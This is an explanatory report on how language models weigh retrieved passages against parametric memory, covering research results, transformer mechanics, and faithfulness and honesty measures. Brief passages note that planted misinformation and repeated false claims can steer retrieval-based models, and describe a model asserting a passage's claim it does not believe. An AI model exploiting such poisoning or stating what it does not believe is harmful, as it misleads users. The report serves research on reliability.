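# Whether language models rely on retrieved evidence or parametric memory, and how activation steering affects this

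## What does it mean for a model to answer from documents or from memory?

A large language model can answer a factual question from parametric memory or from retrieved evidence. Parametric memory is what the model can answer using only its weights, the numbers set during training. Retrieved evidence is text that a search program fetches from an outside source and places in the prompt. The two often agree, so which one the model uses matters mainly when they disagree. Developers mostly add documents to correct or update what the model learned in training, but documents can be wrong too. Some researchers try to control how much a model relies on each source through active retrieval, in which the system decides during generation whether and when to fetch documents. Others use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it runs.

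*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a conflict between a model's memory and a document. When asked what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, with no document in the prompt, a model answers malaria. This closed-book answer is used to measure what the model remembers. The same question is then asked with a passage saying that Tesla returned to his birthplace, Smiljan, caught cholera and spent nine months in bed. Cholera is the correct answer. Kortukov and colleagues write the closed-book answer to a question q as f(q), and the answer with a passage c as f(q, c). They call it a "knowledge update" when the two answers differ.

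Experimenters can just as easily build the reverse case. In an older example that the same paper reprints, the model's memory correctly gives Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, but the prompt contains a passage that says the capital is Néma, a town in Mauritania. Such a passage, written to support a false answer, is called counterfactual. The model does better here by answering from memory. We therefore can't judge whether a model was right to follow a document without knowing something about the document.

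### From question to grounded answer

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that when models rely on their weights alone, their knowledge is hard to expand or revise, their predictions are hard to trace to a source, and they sometimes hallucinate, that is, produce fluent statements with no basis. People can read, edit or replace an outside store of text without retraining the model.

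Work begins before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all, and ran each through a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors form the index. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector of the same length, which is the query. Ranking compares the two: for a question vector u and a chunk vector v, the system sets

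P(chunk | question) ∝ exp(u · v),

so that chunks whose vectors point the same way as the question's come out on top. Other retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, rank by overlapping words instead. The system keeps the best few chunks and joins their text to the question. A language model (BART, with 400 million parameters, in the 2020 system) then generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one.

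In one version of the original design the generator handled each chunk separately, and the system weighted the results by how well the chunk had ranked:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(chunk | question) × P(answer | question, chunk),

with the sum running over the chunks it kept. Lewis and colleagues also trained the query network and the generator together on pairs of questions and answers. A popular later arrangement is plainer: it leaves the language model as it is and pastes the passages into the prompt.

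Retrieval can make a model's answers follow its documents. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a document index from one date or the other. With the index that matched the year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the documents.

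But the model doesn't have to use the passage it receives. The passage only changes the input from which the model predicts the next token, and every token in the vocabulary still gets some probability, including the ones that spell "malaria". On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. A system that could only copy spans from its documents would have scored zero on those questions. Lewis and colleagues point out that clues in the text may have helped with some of the answers, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone.

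In their other example, the system was writing a quiz clue about Hemingway. The document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first token of the title, but its influence then dropped. BART, given the words "The Sun" and no documents, also completed the title. So the document seems to have prompted the model to begin the title, which the model then completed from its weights. A single sentence can therefore draw on both sources.

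### Where memory runs thin

Retrieval helps most with facts that few people write about. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions drawn from a database of facts, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web discusses each question's subject. They tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, got 16% right without documents, and GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. Larger models did better on PopQA as a whole, but nearly all of the gain came from questions about popular subjects. On the same 4,000 questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given a passage from a neural retriever, beat davinci-003 answering from memory.

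In the same experiment, retrieval with davinci-003 turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of all questions, but turned a right answer into a wrong one on another 10%. The top passage contained the correct answer in 88% of the helpful cases and only 14% of the harmful ones. In most of the harmful cases, the retriever had found the wrong page. For example, the model correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter without retrieval, but changed its answer when the retriever supplied a biography of an applied mathematician with the same name.

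These models are several generations old, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. Recall is still uneven in newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact without any conflicting text. Overall accuracy in the base versions of Qwen3 rose from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion, and the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. Across the models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, recall of capitals and official languages was 85% or higher. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book.

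That last result can mislead researchers who study conflicts between documents and memory. A model with no memory of a fact will tend to give the passage's answer because nothing competes with it. From the outside, this looks just like a preference for documents, so researchers need a closed-book test to tell the two apart.

### What counts as a conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the contradictory information is. In a context-memory conflict, text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric memory. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of text in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search returns one current page and one outdated one. In an intra-memory conflict, which can occur without any document, the model gives different answers to different phrasings of the same question because its training data were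 inconsistent. Researchers still use this division. For example, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents whose stored memories contradict their written procedures, and classes that as a special form of inter-context conflict.

From here on, this report covers context-memory conflict, the type researchers have studied most. It is also easier to experiment on because added context gives some control over it (*Where Knowledge Collides*, 2026). The types of conflict overlap, though. If rephrasing a question changes the model's closed-book answer, it also changes whether a given passage conflicts with the model's memory.

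Whether a passage conflicts with a model's memory depends on the model as well as the passage. Kortukov and colleagues looked for questions where a model's closed-book answer was wrong and a real, accurate passage contradicted it. On Natural Questions, they found such conflicts for 54% of questions with Llama2-7B but 39% with the larger Mixtral-8x7B. A fixed list of "conflicting documents" would therefore test different things in different models, which is why Xu and colleagues advise selecting questions separately for each model.

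The survey traces context-memory conflict to two main causes, outdated memory and misinformation. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model whose training ended before that final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, so it should rely on a news report in the prompt instead. When the passage is misinformation, which an adversary may have planted on the web for a retriever to find, the model should rely on its memory, but a false passage can look just like a news report. The right source also depends on what the user wants. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze object that earlier analyses mostly assumed a task in which the model should always rely on the passage, whereas tasks differ in the knowledge they call for.

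### How a transformer produces the next token

The way a model computes helps explain how a passage and a memory can compete. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only type as the standard design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Such a model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text, usually by drawing from those probabilities, and repeats.

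*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes a prompt. Each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Within each layer, two kinds of component add to the stream.

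Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights, which sum to 1, to that position and every earlier one. It then takes the weighted sum of their residual streams, transforms it with a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward block works on a single position. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of the block as a store of keys and values. Each key is a pattern that the incoming vector may match, and each value is a vector that the block adds in proportion to the match. Under this interpretation, a key that represents Tesla and illness could lead the block to add a vector that favours "malaria".

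After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by another learned matrix to get one score per token, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every component only adds, the score for a token t splits into a sum:

logit(t) = w_t · (starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward blocks),

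where w_t is the vector that the matrix holds for t. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers also perform.) The logits of "cholera" and "malaria" are two such sums over the same components, and some of these may push one up while others push up its rival. Activation steering usually works by adding one more vector to the residual stream.

In the Tesla example, the final position starts with only the vector of the prompt's last token. Information from the passage has to reach it through attention heads, because feed-forward blocks have no access to other positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components. Attention heads do not carry only information from the document, however, since a head can also bring over something that a feed-forward block added at an earlier position, for instance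 at the word "Tesla", and what a head does with its input also depends on weights learned in training.

### Source, truth and honesty

Discussions of "grounded" or "trustworthy" answers tend to conflate three questions: which source an answer came from, whether it is true, and whether the model was honest in giving it. A good result on any one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others.

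Whether an answer comes from a document or from memory doesn't determine whether it is true. One PopQA question is "In what country is Pierre?", meaning the city in South Dakota. From memory, davinci-003 answered France. When the retriever returned a biography of an American basketball player called Pierre, the model answered the United States. That answer came from the document and is true, but only by luck, since the document is about somebody else. Faithfulness means agreement with the supplied text, whether or not the text is true, so a model that answers "Néma" when given the passage about Néma is perfectly faithful but wrong.

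Honesty is distinct from both accuracy and faithfulness. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) applies this distinction by comparing the model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T. Accuracy is agreement between B and T, and a lie is a statement with S ≠ B that the speaker intends the listener to accept. A model that believes the answer is malaria and says so is therefore honest but mistaken. A model that still believes Paris is the capital but asserts Néma in its own voice is faithful to the passage but dishonest. It would be honest if it wrote "according to the passage, Néma".

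All of this requires finding B, the model's belief, and documents make that harder. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, when nothing pressures it to lie. They excluded prompts that claim to present new evidence from their test, because these might change the belief or make the model less certain. A retrieved passage is such a prompt. When a model that answered malaria closed-book reads the biography and answers cholera, it may well have changed its mind, in whatever sense it has one, so it would be a mistake to call the second answer dishonest because it differs from the first. The closed-book answer shows what the model remembers, not necessarily what it takes to be true after reading something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and states that honesty has no operational definition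 where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. It is much easier to measure how often a model follows its documents when they conflict with its memory, but that shows only which source its answers come from.

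## Which source do models follow when the two disagree?

Early experiments on context-memory conflict seem to contradict each other. In one well-known study, models often gave the answer stored in their parameters even when a passage supported a different one, while in another they mostly adopted the passage's answer. The two teams made their counterfactual passages in different ways, which accounts for much of the difference in results.

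### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting passage with another answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States enters the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The models were mainly versions of T5, which the researchers first trained to answer questions from passages, using either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. From its answers to the altered passage they computed a memorisation ratio,

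M = p(original answer) / (p(original answer) + p(substitute answer)),

which leaves out answers that match neither.

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set, while the model trained on NewsQA did so up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither and were usually wrong.

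Much of what these models remembered came from their question-answering training. For the model trained on Natural Questions, M was 27% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% on the rest. Models trained with less relevant passages also kept their remembered answers more often, presumably because they had learned that passages were of little use. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the 27% fell to 2%, so how much a model relies on memory depends partly on its training.

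Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names produced unconvincing passages. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument, a strong clue to the old answer. The researchers tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2 and Llama 2. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote out the background to its answer. The researchers then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. The passage about Néma is one of these. They dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its memory of those facts was not firm. On the remaining questions, the model chose between its remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

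The models tended to keep their remembered answers when the passages had swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. The same models mostly chose the answer in the passage when it was written fluently. The contradiction between the two studies is therefore due in good part to the kind of passage each one used.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study and followed it about 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues' newer one. The text of Longpre and colleagues' paper contains no such 47% average. Its closest number is 47.5%, the share of a small sample of "other" answers that the model had made up. Xie and colleagues give their single-passage results in the main text only as a chart. Their nearest printed figure is a memorisation ratio of 3.7%, for ChatGPT on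 PopQA with two passages against its memory and none for it. The same ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2, so 96% would be too high as a summary of all the models. Jeripity Venkata also describes a "49-percentage-point gap" between the studies, but this subtracts the share of answers that kept to memory in Longpre and colleagues' study from the share that followed the passage in Xie and colleagues'.

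The effect of fluency holds in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues used a prompt with a single false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 of their open models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57). Extra length can't explain all of this, because adding unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

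### Real documents

Fluent passages about Néma are still artificial. Kortukov and colleagues used six sets of questions with real, accurate passages to test whether Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B would correct their wrong closed-book answers.

The models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They were much more likely to misread the passage and switch to a different wrong answer than to ignore it. Averaged over the six sets, Llama2-7B kept its old answer 1.6% of the time, switched to the correct one 77% of the time and switched to a different wrong one 21% of the time.

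In tests with real documents, but not in those with artificial ones, it also became clear that Llama2-7B was more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if the passage mentioned it. Real documents often mention several people or places of the same type, and one of these may be the answer the model already had in memory. For example, one question asks who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model had answered Beyoncé without the passage. Depending on the question set, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the cases where Llama2-7B kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflict cases.

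Kortukov and colleagues tested whether mentioning the wrong remembered answer itself caused the failure. They added that answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text", which a human reader would know to disregard. On Natural Questions, this raised the share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. Masking the answer where it already appeared lowered the share by at most 1.8 points in any of the three models, but the rates started too low to fall much further.

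These models date from 2023, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The design also favours the passage. Every passage contained the correct answer, which real retrievers can't guarantee, and every remembered answer was wrong, so the models may have learned little about these subjects. The low rates don't show that a passage would override a correct and well-learned answer just as easily.

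*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six newer models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, respond to false and correct passages in ten languages. On questions adapted from PopQA, when a model's own answer was correct, it kept that answer only 13.4% of the time after reading a passage that contradicted it. When its own answer was wrong and the passage was right, it switched to the correct answer 81.0% of the time. Models' readiness to follow documents therefore makes retrieval useful but also exposes them to false information.

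On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, models kept correct answers 28.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models hold on to conclusions they have reasoned out more than to simple facts. That may be right, but the format could also contribute. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that fails to follow the passage for any reason will appear to have relied on memory.

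### A document alone, or after a first answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had mixed up three situations. When a model sees only a contradicting document, the document's coherence matters most in determining which source the model follows. When the model's own answer is already in the conversation, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the instructions specify which source to use, the instructions matter most.

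To test this, he took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, he drew a wrong answer at random from answers of the same type and stated it confidently in one sentence, such as "The director of [the film] is David Nutter." He tested five models on the questions in 8,970 calls, and a follow-up experiment on instructions added 1,000 more.

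In the document-alone condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In the main test of prior commitment, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table shows the context-following rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the document's answer.

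| Model | Document alone | After its own answer (all) | After its own answer (little-known subjects) | After its own answer (well-known subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

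When given only the document, every model except Llama followed it almost all the time, even on famous subjects. After giving a first answer, four of the five models followed the document noticeably less, and the subject's fame began to affect how often they followed it. DeepSeek's low rates in this condition are not entirely due to reliance on memory, because about a quarter of its replies matched neither the document's answer nor the remembered one.

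Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of fame with a logistic regression, in effect

log-odds of following the document = a + b × log(page views + 1).

The estimates of b ran from −0.38 to −0.50 across the five models. Each one-unit increase on the logarithmic scale multiplies the odds of following the document by e^b, which lowers them by roughly 32% to 39%. The study also tested whether models hold unstable facts less firmly, using the number of edits to an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as a measure of instability. The number of edits made no difference after controlling for page views. Edits might matter more for facts that change, though, because PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film.

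How the researcher presents the earlier answer also matters. In another version, the user told the model, "You said [answer]", in the same message as the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then followed the document 98.2% of the time, almost as often as with no earlier answer. DeepSeek followed it 80.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% in the two-turn version. Llama's results were about the same in both versions.

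The results warrant caution, partly because the study is a preprint by one independent researcher, Jeripity Venkata. His program scored answers by looking for matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames, and it couldn't reliably distinguish endorsing a name from mentioning it to reject it. Some of the random wrong answers were absurd, such as one that made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone document, the effect of fame on Llama shrank but remained statistically significant.

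In the two-turn test, the user's reply also tells the model that the sources disagree, in addition to following an earlier answer, so part of the drop could come from being told about the disagreement. The paper's discussion of safety also mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, which is its rate on little-known ones. The correct figure is 71.0%, which is much less alarming.

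Other evidence on fame is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues used word frequency to estimate how often a country appears in training text. Of the 31 models they tested, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, frequency had almost no effect. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency measure may not match Qwen's training data.

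### What the task asks for

The largest differences in Jeripity Venkata's study came from the instructions. On 100 PopQA questions, one prompt told the model to answer only from the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With the document-only prompt, all five models followed the false sentence in 100% of the answers he counted. With the own-knowledge prompt, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. These overall rates appear to leave out replies that matched neither source, since the separate rates for little-known and well-known subjects average lower, but the drop is large either way. Gemini can evidently set a document aside but usually does so only when the user asks, which explains its results in the earlier test.

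Sun and colleagues found that such an instruction can fail badly. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they selected questions on which it gave the same answer across several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then gave it a passage that supported its answer or one that contradicted it, either plausibly or implausibly. For example, if a model's answer is that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

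The models did different tasks with the same passages. When a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict between the passage and its parametric memory made little difference. When it had to answer from the passage and ignore its memory, all six models did worse if the two conflicted. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that matched it.

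When the models were told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, passages that contradicted their memory still influenced their answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy, meaning how often it repeated its own earlier answer, was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. The plausible passages came from datasets in which both answers have real support, so the drop shows that the model failed to follow instructions, but not necessarily that it replaced a true answer with a false one.

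GPT-5.2's score of 33.7% seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5 following the document only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. The difference could come from the models, but the passages also differed. Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence with a randomly chosen name and warned that it might be wrong, while Sun and colleagues used full passages arguing for an answer that has real support. GPT-5.2 scored much better with implausible passages, which suggests that the type of passage matters a great deal. An instruction to rely on memory seems to work well against a bare false claim, but it may work much less well against a convincing one. This remains a guess because nobody has yet tested both kinds of passage on the same model with the same instruction.

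Sun and colleagues also added explanations of why the passage contradicted the model's view. These made the models rely more on the passage, which helped when they were supposed to answer only from it and hurt when they were supposed to answer from memory. Repeating the passage to the same length worked at least as well for answering from the passage and interfered less with answering from memory.

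The same conflict can distort experiments, because many researchers use one language model to grade another's answers. The grader should compare each answer with a reference answer, but its own knowledge can interfere. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer is yes. GPT-4o marked a model's answer wrong because it contained dangerous advice, even though the answer agreed with the reference that home treatment is possible. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human grader and 0.90 between two humans.

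Even without explicit instructions, small changes of wording can reverse the outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and changed only how they asked for the capital. When they wrote "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B almost never preferred the remembered capital to the false one. When they had it complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the remembered capital 95% of the time. The largest swing in each GPT-2 model was only 7 to 16 points, so results from older models are a poor guide to this sensitivity. All the models completed raw text without the usual chat format, and the swings might be different in a chat assistant.

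This makes it risky to call any model "context-following" or "memory-reliant" on the basis of one prompt. Larger models tend to favour memory more. Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.53 between model size and the share of remembered answers, where +1 would mean that every larger model gave more of them. But the effect of additional training after the base stage varied by model family. On average, it lowered the share by about 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by about 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

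### More than one passage

Retrieval systems usually return several passages, which may support different answers. Xie and colleagues found that models tend to choose the answer most passages support, but are biased towards the one they already remember. On PopQA, with one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 65% and ChatGPT's was 43%. The ratios fell to 50% and 30% when two passages opposed the remembered answer and one supported it, and rose to 91% and 86% when two supported it and one opposed it. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer only 9% of the time when two passages opposed it and none supported it, but half the time when one supporting passage was added. This resembles the Beyoncé example, where a mention of the remembered answer was enough to make some models keep it.

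The order of the passages mattered for some models. Llama2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came last, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

Giving a model many passages does not completely remove the influence of memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports experiments with Fusion-in-Decoder, a model built to read many passages at once. Even when the researchers altered every passage, 2% to 15% of memorisation remained. When they altered only some, the model tended to give the original answer.

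Repetition alone also affects which source a model follows. With one extra copy of the false sentence, every Pythia model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested preferred the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. An attacker might therefore gain a lot by getting the same claim onto several pages, though these models are old and the experiment repeated a single sentence in one prompt.

Even irrelevant passages can stop a model from giving the answer it remembers. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage with each question, using questions for which they had already established that it had a firm answer. ChatGPT gave that answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama2-7B chose an irrelevant answer 92% of the time. A model that doesn't give its remembered answer is therefore not necessarily following the document.

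The table lists the main factors and the size of their effects. The percentages come from different models and prompts, so they give only a rough idea of which factors matter most.

| Factor | Direction of the effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the passage | A fluent, coherent passage makes models follow it more | Consistent but variable: a rise of 1 to 57 points across 31 open models (Fouilhé and colleagues) |
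| Fame of the fact | Models keep well-known facts more often | Weak for a lone document in four of five models; after a first answer, 21 to 31 points in four of five (Jeripity Venkata); absent in some Qwen3 models (Fouilhé and colleagues) |
| Prior commitment | A model that has already answered follows the document less | About 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 43 for DeepSeek V3, under 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (Jeripity Venkata) |
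| Task wording | Models follow the source that the instructions name, but less reliably when a plausible passage opposes their memory | Very strong: 29 to 94 points with one-sentence documents (Jeripity Venkata); GPT-5.2 still failed often with plausible passages (Sun and colleagues) |
| Number of passages | Models tend to side with the majority, with a lean towards memory | Strong: from 30% to 86% remembered answers in ChatGPT as support for memory rose from one passage in three to two in three (Xie and colleagues) |
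| Remembered answer appears in the passage | Models keep it more often | Small in 2023 models: 2 to 11 points in Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B (Kortukov and colleagues) |

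## How is honesty measured when the sources conflict?

A context-following rate shows which source a model used. Researchers need other measures to tell whether the answer was right, whether it matched what the model internally represents as true, and whether the response mentioned that the sources conflicted.

### What each measure compares

Researchers can score faithfulness and factual accuracy by almost the same procedure. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of retrieval-augmented answers to questions about climate, used a language model to split each answer into claims and judge whether the evidence supported each one. The evidence was the passages the system had retrieved when scoring faithfulness, and material from a knowledge base when scoring accuracy. A claim copied from a false passage can therefore be scored as faithful but inaccurate. Conversely, a true answer scores low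 on faithfulness if the supplied text doesn't support it, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*.

Here, "faithfulness" means agreement with the supplied text. Some researchers instead use the word for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) distinguishes the two senses because a step can reflect how the model reasoned and still contradict the supplied text.

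Researchers disagree about when a model should abstain, or decline to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that contains the key information and another that lacks it. The model should answer with the first and abstain with the second, even if it could have answered from memory. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) has the model abstain only when neither its memory nor the retrieved text can supply the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and given a passage about French cheese. If it answers "Paris" from memory, it fails by the first standard and passes by the second. The first standard suits a lawyer who wants answers only from a case file, but most people asking a general question would prefer the second.

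Whether an answer is honest can depend on disclosure, which means telling the user that the sources disagree. In the Néma example, if the model still takes Paris to be the capital, answering only "Néma" would be faithful to the passage but dishonest. The answer would be honest if the model added that it remembers Paris. Honesty also depends on the user's question. If the user asks what the passage gives as the capital, "Néma" is honest, although a benchmark with "Paris" as the correct answer will mark it wrong. If the user asks what the capital was and the model has come to believe the passage, "Néma" is honest but mistaken.

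Honesty is harder to judge when a developer tells the model to answer only from the documents and the user can't see that instruction. The model is doing what the developer asked, but the user may take "Néma" as the model's own view. Whether the reply is dishonest depends on whose understanding of it matters, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer can't settle this.

### A worked example

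Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without documents. An experimenter then asks each question again with a passage supporting a false answer. The model adopts the passage's answer 60 times, keeps its remembered answer 30 times and abstains 10 times. Two formulas describe which source it followed:

context-following rate = passage answers / all conflict questions = 60/100 = 60%

memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + passage answers) = 30/90 = 33%

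The second is the ratio that Longpre and colleagues introduced. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because the ratio leaves out the 10 abstentions. The ratio can mislead when a model often abstains. A model that kept its remembered answer 3 times, followed the passage 6 times and abstained 91 times would also have a memorisation ratio of 33%.

Accuracy is 30%, since only the remembered answers are true. Honesty can't be calculated from these counts at all, but we can put limits on it. Assume that the 30 remembered answers are sincere and that an abstention is not a lie. If the passages changed the model's mind all 60 times, every reply was honest. If they never did, only 40 were. So honesty lies somewhere between 40% and 100%. (Even the abstentions are debatable: "I can't confirm this" is fair, but "I don't know" is false if the model does know.)

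Suppose that in 20 of the 60 adopted answers, the model also says that it remembers a different answer and states what that answer is. The table shows what changes.

| Measure | Without disclosure | With disclosure in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context-following rate | 60% | 60%, or 40% if the scorer puts mixed answers in a separate class |
| Memorisation ratio | 33% | 33%, or 43% (30/70) with a separate class |
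| Accuracy | 30% | 30%, or 50% if merely mentioning the true answer is enough |
| Abstention | 10% | 10% |
| Disclosure of the conflict | 0% | 20% |
| Honesty | 40% to 100% | 60% to 100% |

The user is much better off in the second case, because they can see from those 20 replies that something may be wrong. But the two source-choice measures and accuracy may not change, and any change would come from how the scorer handles replies containing two answers.

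### Rewards for following and for being right

Two widely cited benchmarks would grade this model in opposite ways. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) rewards faithfulness to the context. It has about 4,900 problems, with instructions to use only the information in the context. In 2,400 of these, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another 1,500, two documents give different answers and the model should reply "conflict". In the last 1,000, the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow it anyway. For example, one passage claims that wood is magnetic, and the model is expected to give that as the reason a branch floats on water.

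GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a passage with a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. Humans did so 95% of the time on a sample. GPT-4o was told to use only the context, so Ming and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure. But the score doesn't distinguish replies that misread the passage from replies that rejected its false answer, and a student revising for an exam would want the model to reject it.

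The models also struggled to abstain. When the answer was missing from the passage, all 18 chat models scored 13.6 to 68.4 points lower than they did with the original passages. Success at spotting a disagreement between two documents varied widely by model family, with the GPT-4 models averaging about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%. Ming and colleagues also tested the instruction to report conflicts on problems with ordinary, consistent passages, where it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

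Developers don't always run all of FaithEval. *Thomson* (2026), a model report that relates the benchmark to legal practice, lists only the "unknown" and "conflict" problems. A model can't earn points on these problems by repeating a false passage, as it can on the full set, so the two scores aren't comparable.

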